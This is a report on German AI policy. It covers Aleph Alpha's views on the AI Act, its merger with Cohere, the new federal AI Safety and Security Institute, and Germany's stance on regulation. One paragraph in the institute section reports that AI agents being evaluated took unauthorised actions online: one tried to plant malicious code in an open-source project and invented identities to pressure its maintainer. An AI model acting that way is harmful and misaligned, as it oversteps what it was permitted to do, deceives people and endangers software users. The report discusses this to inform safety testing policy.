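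Andrulis asked how a small or medium-sized firm was supposed to do this, since it would need to have or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection and health, at a cost nobody could predict. In his view, large American companies were calling for strict rules partly because they had large legal teams to meet such demands. He said customers were already raising the future law in contract negotiations, although its wording was still changing. He wanted AI law to focus on responsible and safe use, and to leave copyright, data protection and climate to other legislation.

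He had an obvious commercial interest, but his point about fixed costs is correct. A legal review that costs a million euros is trivial for Google but a serious expense for a company that has raised 28 million in total.

The case for binding duties is nevertheless strong. Only the developer knows what went into the training data and can test the model before customers such as hospitals rely on it. A flaw in one model also reaches every product built on it, so looking for it once at the source costs less. If testing is voluntary, a careful developer pays for it while careless competitors do not. Testing before delivery matters even more in Aleph Alpha's business, because the developer can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty version once a model runs on a customer's isolated servers.

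Andrulis's position is also inconsistent. He wanted users to know the developer's methods, but the duties he listed as excessive included providing extensive technical documentation and comprehensible instructions. Customers need both if they want to take responsibility for a model.

The final AI Act partly accommodated Andrulis by scaling developers' duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, with exemptions for many open models, but the heaviest duties fall mainly on models above the systemic-risk threshold. Aleph Alpha was not close to that threshold. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model as large as the biggest Luminous would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach it, while Meta trained the 70B version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, on 2 trillion.

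Andrulis warned in the statement that AI would soon carry out complex office work, and that Germany, whose economy depends on highly qualified knowledge workers, could lose a large part of its income to foreign competitors. He added that "we" could not stop or slow the development, only shape it to some extent. The statement does not discuss catastrophic risks such as loss of human control or AI-assisted weapons, but this is weak evidence of his views on them, because the committee had asked him about dependence on foreign models, supply-chain rules and economic opportunities. The statement uses "safe" to mean reliable and accountable in ordinary use.

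### The deal with Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells language models to companies and governments. On 24 April 2026 it and Aleph Alpha announced a plan to "join forces". The plan followed an agreement on AI cooperation that the digital ministers of Canada and Germany had signed in Munich ten weeks earlier, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

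The terms of the deal are those of a takeover, although the companies called it an alliance and then a merger. The combined company keeps Cohere's name and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. Claw Times, citing The Next Web, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 percent of it and Aleph Alpha's about 10. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reported an exchange of one Cohere share for every nine Aleph Alpha shares. The two reports are compatible, because the final split also depends on how many shares each company has. At the combined company's reported value of about 20 billion dollars, Aleph Alpha's 10 percent would be worth about 2 billion.

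The Schwarz Group promised 500 million euros, or about 600 million dollars. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this a "structured financing commitment" to Cohere's next funding round, so it was not a payment for Aleph Alpha. The wording does not specify how much of the money will buy ordinary shares. The combined company will offer its services on STACKIT, the group's cloud. The Schwarz Group is a part-owner of Aleph Alpha, the lead investor in its buyer, Cohere, and a supplier to both.

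The companies signed the actual agreement on 16 September. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined company would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees. Scheer is to become chief operating officer and Weinbach chief research officer. Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and investment in both home countries. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that it had closed.

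Meanwhile, Cohere raised far more money than Aleph Alpha ever did. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* the first part of a round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, which would value the company at 35.7 billion (about 24 billion euros). The Schwarz Group is leading the round, and the other investors include Nvidia. The amount each investor is contributing is mostly unknown. Börse Online carried an agency report that had been corrected to remove the word "billions" from a headline about the Schwarz Group's contribution.

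The Canadian government is an exception. It agreed to invest up to 1.14 billion US dollars, which would buy a stake of roughly 4.5 percent at that valuation. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Cohere would keep its headquarters in Canada, and the company will invest about 1.2 billion dollars in computing infrastructure there by 2030.

Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reported on 26 November that the finance ministry had approved a symbolic federal stake with extensive special rights, for which Germany is paying one euro. The digital ministry confirmed this. In return, Cohere has committed to strengthen Germany's competitiveness in AI and secure jobs, research and investment in the country.

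A one-euro stake carries no meaningful voting power, so its value depends on the rights in the contract. The reported guarantees cover economic activity in Germany. Knauth mentions no federal veto over a later sale of Cohere, and no right to keep using and developing its models if the company changed hands. Those two rights would protect best against a foreign cutoff. The special rights may well include them, but this isn't clear from the public description.

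### A stronger supplier or a lost champion?

Supporters of the deal believe the combined company can compete with American suppliers, which Aleph Alpha had little prospect of doing alone. Fortune (2026) placed the deal in a movement of "middle powers", including France, Japan and South Korea, that want alternatives to American and Chinese AI. The new Cohere would be valued slightly above France's Mistral, which raised money in September at a valuation of 21 billion euros. Cohere's software can run on a customer's own machines, even without an internet connection.

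The Decoder presents the sale as proof of Europe's dependence. In its account, early calls for a European alternative to GPT-3 were ignored, and by the time governments acted, years later, the American companies had divided up the market. Former Aleph Alpha shareholders, some of whom are not German, will own about a tenth of Cohere, or around 8 percent once the new round is complete. Most decisions about which models to build will be made in Toronto.

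The supporters have the better argument about capability, because by April 2026 Germany had no independent frontier AI company to save. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build frontier models nineteen months earlier, and its founder had left. The critics are right about control. A German ministry running a Cohere model on its own servers could keep using it after a dispute with Canada, but it would have no right to the next version unless the safeguards provide one.

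Aleph Alpha released its Kolibri model in October while the deal was pending, which is some evidence that model-building in Heidelberg will continue. Scheer said Kolibri proved that Germany has the talent to develop competitive models, and Weinbach said the team had designed it to reason in German. The agency report in Pforzheimer-Zeitung gives no test results, so the claim that Kolibri is competitive rests for now on the company's word.

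The federal government is also considering a larger stake in Cohere. At the October valuation, each percent of the company would cost about 240 million euros, seven times what the economics ministry committed to OpenGPT-X and Soofi together.

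## Which federal officials are responsible, and what do they say about safety?

No single member of the German government is in charge of AI. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, comes closest. He is a physicist who ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, before joining Chancellor Merz's cabinet. His ministry handles the AI Act, but the public language models and JUPITER belong to two other ministries, and he shares responsibility for AI safety with the interior minister.

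| Post | Holder | Took office | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minister | Karsten Wildberger | May 2025 | AI Act, federal IT, AI safety institute |
| Research minister | Dorothee Bär | May 2025 | AI research, JUPITER |
| Economics minister | Katherina Reiche | May 2025 | Soofi |
| Interior minister | Alexander Dobrindt | May 2025 | Cybersecurity, AI safety institute |
| President of the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office | Claudia Plattner | July 2023 | Technical security of AI |
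| Parliamentary state secretary, digital ministry | Thomas Jarzombek | May 2025 | Speaks for the ministry on the institute |

Merz also has a direct role as chair of the National Security Council, which the government formed in the summer of 2025 to coordinate security policy (Zinn, 2026). In June 2026 the council made Germany's most important decision on AI safety so far.

### The AI Safety and Security Institute

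The decision followed months of worry about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had warned could uncover weaknesses in operating systems and whose release it had delayed. The German government initially had no access to the model, although the BSI was in contact with Anthropic, according to Newswav's news agency report *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, describes a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system.

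On 8 June the National Security Council decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. The decision came four days before the American order that cut off Anthropic's customers, so the order cannot have prompted it. Germany had endorsed the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany then took more than two years to act.

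The German institute is modeled mainly on Britain's AI Security Institute, which is known for testing advanced systems before their release. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it is also supposed to examine laws for use in a crisis.

For now the institute is "virtual", made up of people and equipment at two existing agencies. The BSI covers security, chiefly protection against cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety, which means preventing models from becoming dangerous themselves. The digital and interior ministries are jointly responsible.

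This core was already working in early August. The official launch followed in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The institute is based in Berlin only for the first phase. Saarland and Bavaria both campaigned to host it, and Saarland still hopes to do so in the second phase.

The institute is supposed to test capable models, analyse their effects on security and advise the government. famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the digital ministry justified the institute at its launch by citing recent AI safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks of losing control of AI systems. The motto is that AI must remain controllable, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026). In the summary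 given by invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), Wildberger wants an institute that can move as fast as the technology, while Dobrindt stressed control.

In their statements, the ministers take loss of control seriously. The institute's resources are harder to judge. The government has published no budget or staff numbers and doesn't seem to have named a director. In late October, it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

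The British institute has 66 million pounds a year, priority access to computing power and higher salaries than the rest of the civil service. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, wants the German institute to test frontier models systematically and send regular reports to the Chancellery, the security council and several ministries. It has asked for the institute to receive at least 100 million euros over the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that.

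Money alone would not solve the recruitment problem, because German budget law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. The people who can test frontier models are also in demand at the companies that build them. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest a limited company wholly owned by the federal government. Their precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay staff more where there are compelling reasons, and carry 30% of its annual allocation into later years.

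That would help with hiring, but it would not make the institute independent. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch's worry about political interference would apply to a company as much as to an agency. He cites the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and put more weight on innovation and American competitiveness. He proposes stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

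### Can it test models before release?

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, because it has no power to demand one. There is no public sign so far that it has tested any. The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and Pralle and colleagues note that even it has had difficulty getting access.

Some companies are willing, in principle, to cooperate with a German AI safety institute. In its August entry in the federal lobby register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI supports creating one and offers its experience from abroad. OpenAI also stands to benefit because, as Wählisch observes, a company can mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate. The institute may also hesitate to criticise a company whose next model it wants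 to examine.

Pralle and colleagues also see the choice of agencies as an obstacle. The Federal Network Agency enforces the AI Act in Germany, and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Developers might fear that the Network Agency would use information they had shown the testers to ask the European Commission to open proceedings. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings about AI risks with the two agencies and withhold confidential details about particular developers.

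Wählisch worries about the opposite, that the institute will find a serious danger and nothing will happen. He asks which authority could demand a correction, when the BSI or the EU's AI Office would have to become involved, and when the government should warn the public.

It's hard to keep developers' test results confidential and also keep regulators informed. Suppose the testers discover that a forthcoming model can break into the control software of German hospitals. A general finding that models are getting better at hacking would be useless to the BSI, which would need to know the affected software and the release date. Strictly separating testers from regulators would therefore block the findings that matter most. The institute could agree with developers in advance that ordinary results stay confidential but evidence of an imminent danger goes to a named authority. Some companies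 might refuse testing on those terms, but an institute that could not pass on such a warning would be of little use to the government.

The tests carry risks too. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them, but it discovered and disclosed the incident itself. Germany's institute will need comparable expertise and stricter controls before it runs such tests, which is another reason the missing budget matters.

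### How broad should its work be?

Bitkom wants the institute to focus on the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. A group that includes Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, the research centre that also took part in Soofi, has drawn up a rival plan. Wählisch reports that DFKI researchers want the remit to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Baum warned against simply building another centre. He wants an umbrella structure that connects science, industry, frontier labs and the authorities.

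The security council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced a broader second phase. Pralle and colleagues report that some proposals in the German debate would add biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and loss of control. They themselves favour including specialised models, such as ones trained on genomes that could help someone design a pathogen.

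A narrow start looks sensible for the institute because Germany already has authorities for data protection and employment law but has had no body that could examine an advanced model for dangerous capabilities. Limiting the work to cybersecurity would be too narrow, though, because the ministry justified creating the institute by citing the risk of losing control of AI. The harms that worry the DFKI group already affect people, but a few dozen testers could not cover all of them as well.

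### Wildberger's call for an international authority

In early September 2026, days after the launch in Berlin, Wildberger called for an international AI authority modelled on nuclear oversight. Later that month he demanded that AI companies do more for safety. Both statements go well beyond the powers of the institute, which cannot inspect companies without their consent or give them orders.

The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the declarations with measurements, cameras and seals, and its board can refer violations to the UN Security Council. The system works fairly well because the material for a bomb is scarce, physical and hard to produce in secret.

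The nearest equivalent in AI is the large data centre. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and check what large training runs were for. A finished model is much harder to control because it is a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy. An AI authority would therefore have to act before or during training, or at the latest before release, and it would need staff who understood what they were inspecting.

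Under the nuclear inspection system, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and only at sites they choose. Most frontier AI developers are in two of those countries, the United States and China. Copying the system for AI would therefore put German computers under supervision and leave the most advanced laboratories largely to their own governments. Wildberger's proposal is worthwhile only if the United States and China accept the same inspections as everyone else, and Germany has little means of making them do so.

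The German institute could still contribute to an international body. Such a body would need shared test methods, and the institute is already exchanging technical knowledge with France, Britain and the EU AI Office. But the minister would be more persuasive in asking other countries for serious inspections if the institute had a director and a budget.

### Merz, Bär and Plattner

Merz has talked about AI mostly as a contest that Europe must not lose. At the inauguration of JUPITER in September 2025, he said that Germany and Europe could still catch up with the United States and China. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November, he argued that Europe should not leave digital technology to those two countries. When he spoke in June 2026 of real threats in everyday life, he listed cyberattacks, espionage and sabotage. These threats come from hostile people and states, and are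 closer to the security council's focus on cybersecurity than to the digital ministry's warnings about loss of control.

Bär's main contribution is the Hightech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted in July 2025. It makes AI one of six key technologies and aims for AI to generate a tenth of Germany's economic output by 2030. For her, sovereignty largely means having research, computing power and companies in Germany. That emphasis is natural for a research minister, but her ministry could also do a lot for safety, for example by funding research on how to test and control models.

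Plattner has been the most sober of them about independence. In August 2025 she told the news agency dpa that Germany could not free itself from foreign technology in the short term, because American companies were years ahead in many areas. She proposed strengthening European products and, in the meantime, putting technical controls around foreign ones so that Germans could use them safely. After supporters of open-source software objected that this sounded like giving up, she clarified that she still considered digital sovereignty an important goal. Her position fits the evidence on chips, where Germany has no domestic alternative to Nvidia. It is less convincing for language models, since an office can already run an open-weight model on its own servers.

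### Four times the computing power, and the state as customer

At the Digital Summit in November 2026, Wildberger set out a programme for growth. Under it, Germany would quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030, the state would become an "anchor customer" for AI companies, and speed would go together with trust.

JUPITER and Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud together have about 33,000 AI chips. Quadrupling those two alone would take another 100,000 chips of the same speed, about as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories would have. The target is therefore demanding but achievable, especially since newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

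The target is much less impressive as an attempt to catch up. A fourfold increase in four years is growth of about 41% a year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. If that pace continued for four years, the world total would be 28 times as large, and Germany would have only a seventh of its present share even if it met its target.

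An anchor customer is a large buyer that commits early, giving a young company predictable income and a reference to show other customers. This could help German suppliers more than grants for building models do, because a contract obliges the company to make something an office can use. Aleph Alpha has already had such contracts with the employment agency and the armed forces' IT provider, and its experience shows that a few public customers may not be enough to keep a company independent.

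Procurement rules limit what Wildberger can do. EU law generally requires open tenders and does not let a ministry choose a supplier because it is German. The ministry can, however, require that a system run on the ministry's own servers or keep working without an outside connection. Such requirements would serve sovereignty directly, and French or Canadian suppliers could meet them too.

There is also a conflict of interest. The federal government is taking a symbolic stake in Cohere, wants to buy more AI from suppliers like it, and is building the institute that should judge whether models are dangerous. The digital ministry is closely involved in all three. If the institute found a serious fault in a Cohere model, publishing it could hurt a company the ministry was promoting. Wählisch warns that the institute could become an extension of industrial policy, and this conflict could make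 that happen. Giving the institute the right to publish without the ministry's approval would be a fairly easy safeguard.

### Germany and the AI Act

Germany has often tried to soften the binding rules that already exist. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy wrote a joint paper that opposed binding legal requirements for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code.

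Germany's responsible ministers were Robert Habeck at the economics ministry and Volker Wissing at the digital ministry. Wissing argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Andrulis had made a similar request to the Bundestag six months earlier. The final Act still made developers' duties binding, although developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

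The present government, which came into office promising to reduce the burden on business, took up a different part of the Act. In November 2025 it joined France in calling for a 12-month delay to the rules on "high-risk" uses. These rules cover AI in regulated products such as machines and medical devices, and AI that helps select job applicants, assess borrowers or decide on social benefits. A day later the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028, and the rest from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on August 2028 and December 2027 in May 2026.

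Germany was also slow to set up enforcement at home. EU countries were supposed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the Bundestag didn't pass the necessary law until 11 June 2026 (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Under the law, established authorities such as the financial regulator BaFin continue to supervise their own sectors, while the Federal Network Agency coordinates them and supervises areas that had no regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). In its bill, the government estimated that the agency would need 33.2 posts for this work and about 6.2 million euros a year, a twelfth of what Bitkom wants for the safety institute.

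Merz and German manufacturers want lighter rules for industrial AI in particular, because it would otherwise be regulated twice. A company that builds a robot arm must already prove under European product law that the arm won't injure anyone, and the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers some safety components that learn. A second assessment under the AI Act would cost money and might add little. A faulty robot arm also does limited, local damage, whereas a frontier model may be able to attack thousands of networks at once.

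Critics reply that product law mainly covers the finished machine. The AI Act also sets requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight, which help explain why a system failed and prevent the next failure. Manufacturers increasingly build on general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model can reach many factories at once.

The government's argument is reasonable for machines that already go through strict testing, but it does not justify the delay for recruitment, credit or social benefits, where the harm is to people's rights and machinery inspections would not detect it. If double regulation were the only problem, Germany could have asked for an exception for industrial products and kept the other deadlines.

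Easing these rules is compatible with Wildberger's demands on frontier developers, because the postponement left those developers' duties in place. His demands do conflict with the 2023 paper, in which Germany resisted binding rules for the same kind of model that he now wants under international oversight. The change of position is easy to defend, because a different coalition was in power then and models have become far more capable since.

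If the change is real, Germany doesn't have to wait for a world authority. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. The AI Office exercises them on the Commission's behalf, and Germany could lend it testers and support it when it acts against a powerful company.
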